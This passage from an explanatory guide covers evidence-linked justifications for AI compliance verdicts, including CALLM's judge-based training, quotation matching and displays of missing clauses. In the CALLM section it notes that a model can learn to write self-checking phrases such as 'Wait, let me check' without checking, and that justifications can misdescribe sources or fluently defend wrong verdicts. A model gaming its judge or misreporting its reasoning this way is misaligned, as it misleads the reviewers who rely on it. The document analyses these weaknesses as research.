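Annex A mentions encrypted connections and staff passwords, which the text has turned into "strong encryption" and "strict access controls". Nothing in the agreement supports "industry-standard". The last sentence contains the whole legal judgement but gives no reason for it, and there is no link to follow. A better version would be:

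> **Verdict:** Unclear. **Rule:** Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", considering the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm. **Found:** Annex A lists encrypted connections, staff passwords and a yearly penetration test [link]. I found no mention of encryption for stored files. **Reasoning:** The data include sick-leave records, which could seriously harm employees if they leaked. Whether passwords protect these records well enough depends on how Tarn stores the records, which the agreement does not describe. **To decide:** Tarn would need to say whether it encrypts stored records and who can open them.

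The better version separates the facts, which the lawyer can confirm in Annex A, from the judgement the lawyer has to make. Its weakest part is the statement about stored files, because the link can't prove that something is absent.

### CALLM and its judge

Developers can train a model to write justifications that follow the rules, rather than rely on a prompt. *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) does this for modern-slavery statements. Australia's Modern Slavery Act requires large companies to publish these statements, which describe what they do about forced labour in their operations and supply chains. The paper's model, CALLM, reads one sentence of a statement with some surrounding text and decides whether the sentence meets a given criterion.

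Experts wrote key rules for each of the nine criteria. For the approval criterion, the rules require the company's principal governing body, usually its board, to approve the statement. It can't delegate this to a committee, and the wording "considered by the board" is not enough. If several companies publish a joint statement, either each company's board or the board of a parent company that controls them may approve it. If neither is practicable, one company's board may approve it with an explanation.

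CALLM started as Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model. During training it wrote four answers to each prompt, every one consisting of a justification and a yes or no. Software scored the answers, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, made the ones that beat their group's average more likely in future. The score was a plain sum of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(tags) + *R*(correct) + *R*(judge).

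The first two parts reward the required layout and penalise excess text. The third is 1 if the yes or no matches the human label. The fourth comes from a second language model, the judge, which rates the justification on six dimensions:

- accuracy, meaning that it applies the rules exactly and misses no relevant gap
- clarity, meaning that logical steps lead to the answer
- fidelity, meaning that it addresses every relevant key rule
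- consistency, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself
- evidence use, meaning that it cites the rules accurately
- self-checking, meaning that it visibly verifies or reconsiders its reasoning

The judge receives the key rules, the justification and the answer, but not the company's sentence, and "evidence" on its list means the wording of the rules. It therefore can't detect when a justification misdescribes the company's statement. The judge is also instructed to look for self-checking phrases like "Wait, let me check" and to cap the score at 0.7 without such behaviour, but a model can learn to write that phrase without checking anything.

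The sum protects accuracy fairly well. If the layout is perfect, a right answer with the worst possible justification scores 3, the same as a wrong answer with the best possible one. When all four answers are wrong, however, training favours the one whose justification the judge rates highest. Xu and colleagues warn that their method can reinforce poor patterns when every answer in a group is weak.

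The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1. It also includes a system from *AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025). Their team, which overlaps with CALLM's, trained a Llama model, also with three billion parameters, to label sentences from the same Australian test statements without writing justifications.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, shown examples | CALLM before training with the judge | CALLM | Classifier without justifications |
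|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.843 | 0.755 | 0.786 | 0.864 |
| Signature | 0.636 | 0.524 | 0.692 | 0.790 |
| Company structure | 0.658 | 0.535 | 0.572 | 0.749 |
| Operations | 0.651 | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.769 |
| Supply chains | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.601 | 0.805 |
| Description of risks | 0.450 | 0.564 | 0.712 | 0.738 |
| Steps to reduce risks | 0.664 | 0.714 | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Remedies for actual cases | 0.601 | 0.397 | 0.570 | 0.667 |
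| Assessing effectiveness | 0.492 | 0.394 | 0.439 | 0.592 |
| Average | 0.617 | 0.559 | 0.639 | 0.738 |

CALLM beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on average but lost to it on five of the nine criteria, and GPT-4o is now an old model. CALLM's score rose from 0.559 to 0.639 during training with the judge, but some of that rise may have come from training for longer, because this stage added 5,000 steps to the earlier 2,000. The classifier did better than CALLM on eight criteria. The two systems differ in their base model and training, so the gap doesn't prove that writing justifications reduces accuracy. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a tool that explains its verdicts is also more accurate. Another model could write justifications for the classifier's verdicts, but they would not faithfully describe how the classifier reached them.

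### Whether better-rated justifications expose more errors

The judge gave CALLM's answers an average score of 0.74 and GPT-4o's 0.53, and it rated CALLM higher on all nine criteria. This was expected because CALLM was trained on that judge's scores. Higher ratings also didn't mean higher accuracy. On company structure, the judge gave CALLM 0.83 and GPT-4o 0.45, although GPT-4o had the higher F1 score.

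Xu and colleagues then asked five volunteers to compare the two models' answers on 54 sentences, six for each criterion, without knowing which model had written which. The volunteers chose the answer they thought better satisfied the compliance rules, using much the same dimensions as the judge. CALLM received 200 of the 270 votes, or 74 per cent. Two volunteers had some knowledge of modern-slavery compliance, but none was an expert.

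A majority of the volunteers agreed with the judge on seven of the nine criteria, which Xu and colleagues describe as strong agreement. But the judge preferred CALLM on all nine, so this agreement shows only that the majority preferred CALLM on seven. On the other two, signatures and remedies, the majority preferred GPT-4o.

Preferring one justification doesn't show that it helps reviewers catch errors. In one pair from the survey, both answers are "yes" for a statement approved by two companies' boards, so a vote for either doesn't show whether the voter would have noticed a wrong verdict. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often readers caught errors, so their study supports only the narrower claim that readers find CALLM's answers closer to the rules.

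The evidence is even weaker when a language model replaces the volunteers. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) compared a human rater with a language model on a wildfire monitoring system. The system's maker has to show that the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, and can do so with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the product to evidence. Two small models judged whether pieces of text in such arguments supported each other and highlighted the words that had influenced their decisions. The product's owner and a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, each rated the highlights from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the highlighted words justified the decision.

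The expert gave the more accurate model average ratings of 2.89 and 3.06 in its two set-ups, and the less accurate model 2.17 and 1.94. The model judge's average ratings for all four were between 3.17 and 3.38. The expert also accepted the more accurate model's predictions as technically correct more often than the other model's, while the judge did the reverse. In one set-up, the expert accepted 50 per cent of the more accurate model's predictions and the judge accepted 11 per cent.

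The study had only 60 items and one expert, who was also a co-author, and it tested highlighted words rather than written justifications. Ikhwantri and colleagues included the model judge partly to guard against the expert's bias, but the judge and the expert disagreed too much for either to confirm the other. The expert's ratings did, however, follow measured accuracy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also warns that a high-quality explanation may not be useful for making a decision, although its tests used language models instead of people. A vendor's claim that a model judge rated its justifications highly is therefore poor evidence that they help experts.

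### How justifications mislead

One common fault is a paraphrase that makes the source sound stronger than it is. A software company wrote, "we believe the nature of our business and supply chains mitigates modern slavery risks." CALLM's justification described this as "a fact-based assertion" and later as a "past event", though the sentence expresses a belief and reports no event. CALLM's verdict matched the human label, and Xu and colleagues present the case as a success. A reviewer who read only the justification would think the company had provided much stronger evidence than it had.

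A paraphrase can also make a plan sound like an existing practice. One company in Bora and colleagues' data stated that it did not currently train employees on forced labour but intended to offer training sessions. "The company provides for employee training" would be a misleading summary. Their system labels such sentences as implemented, planned or lacking, but its F1 score for detecting plans was only 67 per cent on British statements and 58 per cent on Canadian ones. Placing the company's exact words next to the paraphrase lets the reviewer see the difference.

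A justification can also describe every fact correctly but misread the rule. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, an organisation told people about a data breach shortly after it received the results of an investigation. GPT-5 accepted this as notice "without delay", but the duty had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. A reviewer who checked the dates against the file would find them accurate, and would see the error only if the justification stated which event triggers the duty and quoted the provision that establishes this.

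A fluent defence of a wrong verdict is the hardest fault to notice, and a second model used to check the first can produce one too. In one test, faulty text extraction had reduced a sentence about a bus company's approval to "The Board of". The human label was "yes", but CALLM answered "no" and gave a justification that contradicted itself. The judge model flagged the contradiction and wrote that approval by each company's board should count as direct approval, but it still concluded that "no" was correct and gave a score of 0.6.

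Better presentation doesn't seem to solve this. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language, and none of these changes consistently helped language-model raters tell right answers from wrong ones. On school maths problems, all three made the raters worse at this. Making the text sound less certain when the model's confidence was low barely helped either, because the models' confidence often didn't drop when they were wrong.

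New information did help. When Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each answer to a maths problem with several alternatives and mention the disagreements in the justification, the verifiability score rose by 0.02 to 0.08, on a scale where chance is 0.5. This didn't work reliably for factual questions, but their score rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked every claim and marked the doubtful ones.

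People can do some of this checking themselves if they have the documents. In experiments in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants used source evidence to identify persuasive explanations that were inconsistent with the documents. Alder's tool could help its lawyer do the same by checking the agreement several times and reporting any differences between the runs. If four runs cited only clause 8.2 and a fifth found the archive rule in Annex B, the justification should mention the fifth result and link to that paragraph, even if the majority verdict was "satisfied".

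## Extracting the evidence and linking it to the source

Current language models rarely misquote a document, but they often quote too little of it to fully support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer clinical questions and support every claim with a quotation from medical guidelines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 per cent. A compliance tool therefore has to check that its quotations fully support its claims, as well as that they are accurate.

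### Three ways to get a quotation

A tool can write its answer first and then look for supporting quotations, write both together, or select the quotations first and base its answer on them. The order affects what the tool looks for. If Alder's tool first answers that the deletion criterion is satisfied, it will search for text that supports this answer and find clause 8.2. If it first collects every passage about deleting, returning or storing data, it is more likely to find Annex B.

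*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) compared the three procedures on news summaries and long answers to questions, using a Gemini model from 2023. In the paper's select-first method, the model copies relevant spans from the documents, and software drops any span it can't find there. The model then groups the spans, one group for each sentence it will write. Finally, it writes the sentences, and each group becomes the citation for its sentence.

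The method that wrote text and citations together cited whole documents. The answer-first method turned each finished sentence into questions and searched for four-sentence paragraphs that answered them. The table shows the share of sentences that an automatic check found supported, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each sentence cited.

| Procedure | Summaries: supported | Summaries: cited text | Answers: supported | Answers: cited text |
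|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then search | 67.8% | 138 tokens | 50.2% | 149 tokens |
| Answer and citations together | 88.7% | 844 tokens | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens |
| Select first, then write | 72.8% | 75 tokens | 89.3% | 48 tokens |

The automatic check may be unreliable for very long citations. It found support for only 49.8 per cent of the answer sentences that cited whole documents, while human raters found support for 87.6 per cent. With the select-first method, the raters found support for 94.4 per cent of answer sentences, but on summaries the method did worse than whole-document citation, at 79.9 per cent compared with 89.3 per cent.

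Selecting the evidence first also made checking faster. The raters took 22 seconds instead of 47 to check a summary, and 35 instead of 59 to check an answer. Much of this saving probably came from the shorter citations, so a tool that writes its answer together with short quotations might save as much time. Slobodkin and colleagues measured only how long the raters took, not whether they caught more errors.

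The select-first method sometimes added details that weren't in the selected spans. Of 109 sentences that the raters found unsupported, about 42 per cent had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected span or in an adjacent one. The model still had access to the surrounding text while it wrote. A compliance tool can prevent this by passing only the selected passages to the step that decides the verdict, but then any passage that the selection step missed can't affect the verdict.

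Later comparisons haven't settled whether it is better to cite during writing or add citations afterwards. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) ran nearly all their methods on one small Llama model. Adding citations afterwards found more of the right sources on all four datasets, but citing during writing was more precise for checking single factual claims. Human raters found invented or wrong sources in 37 per cent of outputs with citations added afterwards and 41 per cent of those with citations added during writing, both too high for legal work.

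A passage's position in the input can also affect whether a model cites it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) gave small models five documents for each biomedical question, and 81.8 per cent of the citations pointed to the first two. A contract's annexes come last, so a tool with the same bias would tend to overlook them. Running the selection step separately on each clause and annex would reduce that risk.

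A tool can also answer without writing any text of its own. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching research papers that answers questions only with passages copied from them. The system can't invent a statement, but it can still pick the wrong passages. None of these studies tested compliance verdicts. For those, selecting the evidence first seems the best default, because a verdict the model has already given then can't bias the search.

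### Matching the quotation to the document

With any of these procedures, the model usually types out the quotation itself, and it can change a word as it does so. Software then has to find the passage in the original:

1. **Normalise both texts.** The software reduces runs of spaces and line breaks to a single space, makes quotation marks and dashes uniform, and ignores capital letters. It records where each character stood in the original document.
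2. **Search for the exact string.** If the normalised quotation appears in the normalised document, the software has its location. If it appears more than once, the clause number that the model gave can decide between the places.
3. **Fall back to fuzzy matching.** If the exact search fails, the software looks for the most similar passage and accepts it if the similarity is above a set threshold.
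4. **Replace the model's wording with the source's.** The reviewer sees only text copied from the document.
5. **Reject what cannot be found.** The software discards the quotation and flags the verdict that relied on it.

Normalising the text first prevents many false alarms. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.12 per cent of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals appeared word for word in the source. Some of the others failed only because the database stored quotation marks with a backslash in front of them. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test, 44.8 per cent of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, matched the guidelines character for character, and another 23.9 per cent matched after normalisation.

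Fuzzy matching needs a measure of similarity. Yeginbergen and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of different words that two passages share by the number of different words in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

They accepted a match at 0.7. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether research papers are new, instead uses 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and punctuation marks and *T* is the total number in both texts. Any score above 0.6 counts as a match, so almost four words in ten could differ between two passages of equal length.

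Both measures treat every word as equally important, which is dangerous in a contract. Suppose the model misquotes clause 8.2 so that the data are deleted or returned "as the Processor chooses". The real clause has 19 different words, and the misquotation has 18 of them and no others, so the Jaccard index is 18/19, or about 0.95. The software would accept the match although the change gives the choice to the wrong party. Replacing the misquotation with the source text shows the lawyer the correct wording, but the model may have based its verdict on the incorrect version. The tool should therefore reassess the criterion using the source text after any fuzzy match.

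Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments appear in the source in the same order. In a contract, the omitted words could contain an exception, so the tool should restore them before the lawyer sees the quotation.

When the software rejects the quotation behind a "satisfied" verdict, Alder's tool could change the verdict to "unclear". The system in *OpenNovelty* does something similar, automatically withdrawing a finding that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty if it can't verify the supporting quotation. Alder's tool shouldn't do this to verdicts that something is missing, because they have no passage to quote. Rejections can be rare. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which describes a system for checking academic citations, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the model's evidence sentences failed exact, partial and word-overlap matching.

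Once the software has located the evidence, it can link to it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for reviewing summaries of witness testimony. The prototype stores the page and line numbers of each passage, and clicking a citation opens the transcript at that place. A contract tool should also store which version of the document it read, because if Tarn sends a revised draft, the old positions may point to different sentences, and the software has to run the matching again.

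### Scanned pages and tables

A scanned page is an image, so the tool first needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it into text. An exact match then shows only that the quotation agrees with the OCR text. If Annex B were a scan and OCR misread "7 years" as "1 year", the model would quote "1 year" and the string search would find a match. For scans, the evidence link should open the page image with the relevant area outlined, so that the lawyer can read the original.

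Tables cause more failed matches than ordinary text. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), a model extracted facts from climate papers with a quotation for each. Software then compared the quotations with text that an OCR program had recovered from the PDFs. At a similarity threshold of 80 per cent, the software couldn't find 7.7 per cent of the quotations. Excluding quotations from tables and figures reduced this to 1.4 per cent. The paper counts every failure as a hallucination, meaning text that the model made up, although some were probably real table entries that the OCR program had reordered.

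A table cell such as "7 years" is evidence only together with its row label ("Payroll archives"), its column heading ("Storage period") and any footnote, so the tool should store and quote them together. Describing the table in prose is riskier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the guidelines' tables and figures into text, so for those parts an exact match shows only that the answering model copied GPT-4o's description.

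Some content never reaches the model. The software that Recski and colleagues used to convert PDFs replaced many figures and some formulas with a placeholder. If a compliance tool can't read a page, it should flag that page for the reviewer, because searching the recovered text won't find anything on it.

### Real, relevant and sufficient

A quotation must appear in the document, support the verdict, and be enough to settle it. String matching can check only whether the quotation appears in the document.

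Clause 8.2 passes the existence test because the tool copied it word for word. It also supports the verdict of "satisfied", since it covers four of the five sub-requirements for deletion. But it isn't enough to establish that verdict, because it can't rule out a conflicting provision like the one in Annex B.

Farzi and colleagues' prototype rates the accuracy and sufficiency of citations separately. In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million, but the cited testimony gave the amount without mentioning life insurance. The prototype marked the citation as accurate but insufficient, so a lawyer would know to look for evidence that the amount refers to life insurance.

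Models often wrongly accept a passage as support for a claim because it is on the right topic. After finding that models approved citations to the wrong page of a court opinion, Verma tried a stricter prompt. The prompt told models to check whether the quoted words appeared on the page and whether that particular page supported the claim. It also banned phrases like "expressly states" unless the page contained the words or a close paraphrase, and it included an example of a wrong page on a related topic. Depending on the model, detection of wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points for court opinions and 6 to 36 points for legal briefs. The same instructions would suit a model that checks a compliance tool's quotations.

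Most of the quotations in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study failed the test of sufficiency, usually because the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the dose and the purpose. The missing evidence was generally in the sections the model had already read. When a second model searched those sections for the unsupported details, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent.

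A second search of that kind wouldn't help with the deletion criterion, because it looks for more support for a claim, and the problem in Alder's agreement is a contrary passage. An automatic judge could also miss the problem if it was given only the question, the claim and its quotations, as in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study. It would correctly rate clause 8.2 as full support for the claim that Tarn must delete or return all personal data, but the verdict would still be wrong. A tool should test its quotations against every sub-requirement in the rule, including those that the justification doesn't mention.

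### Requiring a quotation for every verdict

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, measured what happens when a model has to quote evidence for each decision. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials from six leading medical journals. The models had to decide whether each trial accepted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear".

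Each model assessed every abstract six times, three times giving only a label and three times giving a label and a supporting quotation. Software accepted a quotation only if it exactly matched a continuous passage in the abstract, ignoring differences in spacing. In a separate step, all three models judged whether the quotation supported the label, seeing only those two items.

In the table, coverage is the share of runs with a valid label other than "unclear". Accuracy comes from a majority vote over the three runs. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the four labels, leaving out the "unclear" answers. Where a cell has two figures joined by "to", the first is for labels alone and the second for labels with quotations. Ranges with a dash show the lowest and highest results from the three judges.

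| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 86.2% to 84.3% | 98.3% to 92.8% | 96.0% to 94.5% |
| Accuracy | 78.5% to 77.5% | 93.0% to 91.0% | 78.5% to 72.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.910 to 0.916 | 0.933 to 0.945 | 0.828 to 0.777 |
| Runs with an exact quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predictions judged supported | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |
| Macro-F1, supported predictions only | 0.924–0.947 | 0.932–0.951 | 0.856–0.917 |

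The models produced exact quotations in 83 to 91 per cent of runs, but not every run included a quotation, and the share of quotations that were exact was higher. GPT-5.2 gave a quotation in only 84.3 per cent of runs and answered "unclear" in the rest. Nearly 99 per cent of its quotations were exact, compared with about 97 per cent for the other two models. Lack of support was a much bigger problem than inexact copying. The judges found that the evidence supported only 48 to 79 per cent of the predictions it came with.

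Asking for quotations made the models perform slightly worse. All three answered "unclear" more often, and Gemini broke the required format in 5.0 per cent of runs instead of 1.5. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant only for Claude. A buyer should therefore measure a tool's accuracy with quotations switched on, because it may be higher without them.

Gemini had the most accurate labels but the least convincing quotations, so a poor quotation didn't necessarily mean a wrong label. Its quotations also varied the most between runs. For the same abstract, their average similarity, measured by shared words, was 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the other two models. A reviewer who rejected every badly supported verdict would therefore overturn many correct ones. It is better to look for other evidence in the document.

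Keeping only the predictions that a judge accepted improved the results. Claude's macro-F1 rose from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge, but about a quarter to a third of its predictions were set aside. The models could also judge their own quotations, and each rejected some. A compliance tool could use such a judge to send weakly supported verdicts to the reviewer first. The reviewer would still have to check some of the accepted verdicts, because a judge given only clause 8.2 would probably accept the deletion verdict.

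The study has some important limits. The judges were models, and their results for the same model's output differed by up to 11 percentage points. Windisch and colleagues also used the full articles to help establish the correct labels, so an abstract sometimes lacked the information needed to assign the right one. Most of the remaining errors involved trials open to both groups that the models labelled as metastatic only. Some of these abstracts mentioned only metastatic patients, so a quotation from one of them would be real and relevant but not enough to determine the label. Requiring a single unbroken quotation may also have made support harder to show, since a trial open to both groups may need two.

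### How much to mark and how much to show

Developers give models conflicting instructions about how long an evidence span should be. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) prompts models for the shortest phrases that make sense on their own and discourages whole sentences. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) prompts models to extract a sentence or list item from contracts that is as concise as possible but understandable by itself.

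In contracts, it is safer to extract the full sentence than the shortest relevant phrase. The shortest phrase that shows a retention period in Annex B is "kept for seven years after the services end". A lawyer who saw only those words might assume that tax law required the storage, but the sentence continues "for product development", which is the reason the agreement fails. Slobodkin and colleagues found a similar effect when they extended each selected span to its full sentence. The share of supported sentences in summaries rose only from 72.8 to 75.0 per cent for their main method, but from 48.9 to 83.9 per cent for a smaller model that selected much shorter fragments.

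The wording of the prompt also affects how well the quotations support the claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues first asked for a "short" passage and then for one that supported every point of the claim. The quotations became 27 per cent longer on average, and the share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11.3 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, the share of all claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 54.0 per cent, so the original instruction to be brief explains part, but not most, of its poor result.

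The tool should highlight only the text needed to settle the sub-requirement, but display more around it. It could highlight one sentence but show the whole clause with its heading, and show a list item together with the words that introduce the list. The lawyer could then notice a qualification in the next sentence without searching for it. A fixed length limit would work less well because the amount of relevant text varies. For one search query, Recski and colleagues marked a single sentence of 92 characters in a passage of 4,700, and 1,447 characters in another passage of 1,902.

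Marking too much also causes problems, as Ahola, Ginzboorg and colleagues from Aalto University, the Norwegian university NTNU and the lift manufacturer KONE found with a prototype for internal security audits. *A Two-Stage LLM System for Automated Compliance Checking* describes the prototype, which turns each requirement of an industrial security standard into a checklist. GPT-5 mini compares every item with the company's evidence, and a fixed rule combines the answers. For each unmet requirement, the system then recommends what evidence the company should provide.

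In tests on two certified devices, the checklist answers agreed across runs 99 per cent of the time, but the recommended evidence was "usually relevant but often overly comprehensive and detailed". The finding about evidence is an early observation without a measurement, and it concerns documents an auditor should ask for, not highlighted passages. Highlighting is likely to have a similar problem, because a model can avoid omissions by including everything related to the topic.

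Recski and colleagues measured this trade-off for highlighted text. They paired search queries with 100 passages, 53 of which contained nothing relevant. With a prompt that encouraged longer selections, Mistral Small marked 73 per cent of the words that human annotators had marked, but about two-thirds of the words it marked were irrelevant, and it left only 35 passages unmarked. A much smaller model trained for the task marked only 45 per cent of the annotators' words, but about two-thirds of the words it marked were relevant, and it left 60 passages unmarked.

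Neither result would be good enough for Alder. With the first model, the lawyer would spend most of the time on irrelevant text and might start to ignore the highlights. With the second, the lawyer would miss more than half of the evidence if they read only the highlights. A tool can reduce the problem by collecting every passage that might bear on deletion, highlighting only those that decide a sub-requirement, and keeping the rest in a list that the lawyer can open. In Alder's agreement, it would highlight only the three passages that together show that the deletion verdict is wrong.

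## Showing that something is missing, scattered or out of force

The tool's verdict on sub-processors is correct, but Alder's agreement contains nothing to highlight to support it. If the tool leaves the document unmarked, the lawyer can't tell a thorough search that found nothing from one that skipped an annex. A stock sentence is hardly better. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a paper on analysing sets of legal documents with language models, includes a prompt that requires the reply "The provided documents do not contain the answer" when the documents don't address a question. The instruction may stop the model from inventing an answer, but the reply gives the reader nothing to check.

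### A display for absence

The tool can show its search instead. For the sub-processor criterion, the lawyer could see this:

| Part of the display | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Not satisfied: no rule on engaging other companies to process the data |
| What would have counted | A duty to get Alder's written approval first, and a duty to bind the other company to the same terms |
| Places searched | Clauses 1 to 9, Annex A and Annex B, each read separately; word search for "sub-processor", "subcontractor", "third party" and "affiliate" |
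| Nearest passages | Clause 5 [link] binds "staff and contractors" to confidentiality but requires no approval for hiring another company. Clause 3 [link] limits Tarn to Alder's instructions but doesn't mention other companies. |
| Parts not read | None; every page had readable text, and the agreement refers to no outside document |

The nearest passages are the most useful, because the lawyer can disagree with the reason given for rejecting them. A lawyer who might have read clause 5 as a rule on sub-processors can see why it was rejected. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) gives a real example from a set of labelled non-disclosure agreements. The question was whether the agreement rules out granting the recipient any right to the confidential information. One contract forbids the recipient to use the information except as the agreement allows. This restricts use but doesn't settle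 whether the recipient gets any rights, so the correct label is "not mentioned".

The last row of the table can change the verdict. If Annex A were an unreadable scan, the tool would have no grounds for "not satisfied" and should return "unclear" with the page number. It should do the same if the agreement referred to a list of sub-processors on Tarn's website and nobody had given the tool that list.

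Reports of missing clauses need more checking than a tool's overall accuracy suggests. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) gave models the full text of 510 commercial contracts and asked which of 41 types of clause each contract contained. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overlooked 11.6 per cent of the clauses present and reported 11.8 per cent of the absent ones as present. Google's Gemini 3 Flash overlooked only 4.5 per cent of the clauses present but reported 19.1 per cent of the absent ones as present.

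Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agreements have no rule on sub-processors. At GPT-5.2's rates, a tool would report the rule as missing correctly for 88 agreements and wrongly for another 104. More than half of its "missing" verdicts would be false, compared with about a third at Gemini's rates. The rates are averages over commercial clauses such as liability caps, and later models may do better. But when most documents contain a clause, even a low rate of overlooking it produces many false reports that it is missing.

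Models also mistake a missing clause for a denial. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026), three models had to decide whether a contract covered a scenario, denied it or didn't address it, and to support each answer with a clause. Their most frequent error was to answer "denied" when the contract had no relevant clause. Requiring a supporting clause may have contributed to this, since a contract that doesn't address a scenario has no such clause. A compliance tool should let the model support a "not addressed" answer with a list of rejected passages instead of a clause.

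### Partial coverage and middling scores

Often only part of a duty is missing. If Tarn had promised to sign written contracts with its sub-processors but had not promised to seek Alder's approval, the verdict would still be "not satisfied". The lawyer would also want to know which part to negotiate.

*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) describes PACE, a system that marks gaps in an organisation's security policies by comparing them with NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security requirements, or controls. For each control, PACE retrieves the most relevant passages, and a model labels the control as fully, partially or not covered. If the control is only partially covered or not covered, a further step lists the missing elements, such as who must carry out a review or how often, and recommends what to add. PACE stores all this in one record with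 the text of the control, the passages and their locations.

Two security researchers labelled 1,007 controls for each of two organisations. They found partial coverage for 42 and 43 per cent of the controls and full coverage for 11 and 13 per cent, so a yes-or-no label would have hidden how many controls were only partly covered. Most of their disagreements were about whether coverage was full or partial. With its best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PACE reached F1 scores of 88.5 and 82.3 per cent. A version that also retrieved passages by meaning, but asked for the label, gaps and recommendation at once, reached 64.9 and 65.4 per cent.

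Expert reviewers rated the correctness of the listed gaps at 4.3 and 4.1 out of 5, and the usefulness of the recommendations at 3.7 and 3.5. In a sample of 200 controls from each of two organisations, the top-ranked passage was enough to support the assessment in 69 per cent of cases at one and 65.5 per cent at the other. Showing only that passage would therefore have been inadequate in about a third of cases.

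PACE is less convincing when it reports that something is missing entirely. Saha and Shukla measured how many of the retrieved passages were relevant, but not how many relevant passages the retrieval missed, and a "not covered" label could be wrong if it missed any. Their record also has no field for where the system searched.

A tool can mark borderline cases with a score instead of a list. Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, trained a small language model to score how well a clause satisfies a rule. The system rejects clauses that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one and sends the rest to a person. Atri chose the thresholds on separate data so that the system would decide as many clauses as possible automatically, with an error rate of at most 2 per cent.

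On the test data, one version decided 98.6 per cent of the clauses automatically and got 1.15 per cent of those wrong. Another version, trained to miss fewer relevant clauses, decided 96.6 per cent and got 3.18 per cent of those wrong, which is above the limit. The review band didn't help, because the error rates were lower, at 0.90 and 3.02 per cent, when the same versions decided every clause. A program that always answered "no" would have made even fewer errors, because only about 0.6 per cent of the clauses satisfied the rule they were paired with. The first version found only 20 per cent of the satisfying clauses. The second found 97.5 per cent, but most of the clauses it picked out didn't satisfy their rule.

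Atri illustrates the review band with an invented clause under which systems should prevent inappropriate access "where feasible". The clause covers the right subject but is too vague to count as compliance. A middling score could alert a reviewer to it, but only a list like PACE's would show that it doesn't limit access to authorised staff. The band also can't catch high-scoring errors. Clause 8.2 matches the deletion duty almost word for word, so it would score above the upper threshold and nobody would review it.

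### When clauses change each other

An annex overrides clause 8.2, which would look sufficient to a lawyer who read it alone. A definition could also narrow the clause. It covers "all Personal Data", so if clause 1 defined that term as data in Tarn's live systems, it would not cover the archives. A tool that quotes clause 8.2 should therefore show the definition beside it.

To do this reliably, the tool needs a map of how the clauses relate. *COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to build it. GPT-4o breaks each clause down into who must do what, to what and when. The system then groups related clauses and links pairs of them. A link can mean that one clause defines a term used in the other, or that it complements, depends on, conflicts with or makes an exception to the other clause, or comes before it in a sequence. In a sample of ten contracts, a human reviewer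 judged 91.4 per cent of the links correct.

One clause they found requires a party to return all confidential information but exempts whatever appears in certain analyses. It also bans representatives from keeping copies, then allows one copy where the law requires it. Alder's agreement has a similar conflict between two passages that are far apart. If the tool had linked clause 8.2 to paragraph 4 of Annex B, it could have shown both whenever it cited either. None of the six types of link records which clause prevails, so the tool would have to store clause 1.4 separately.

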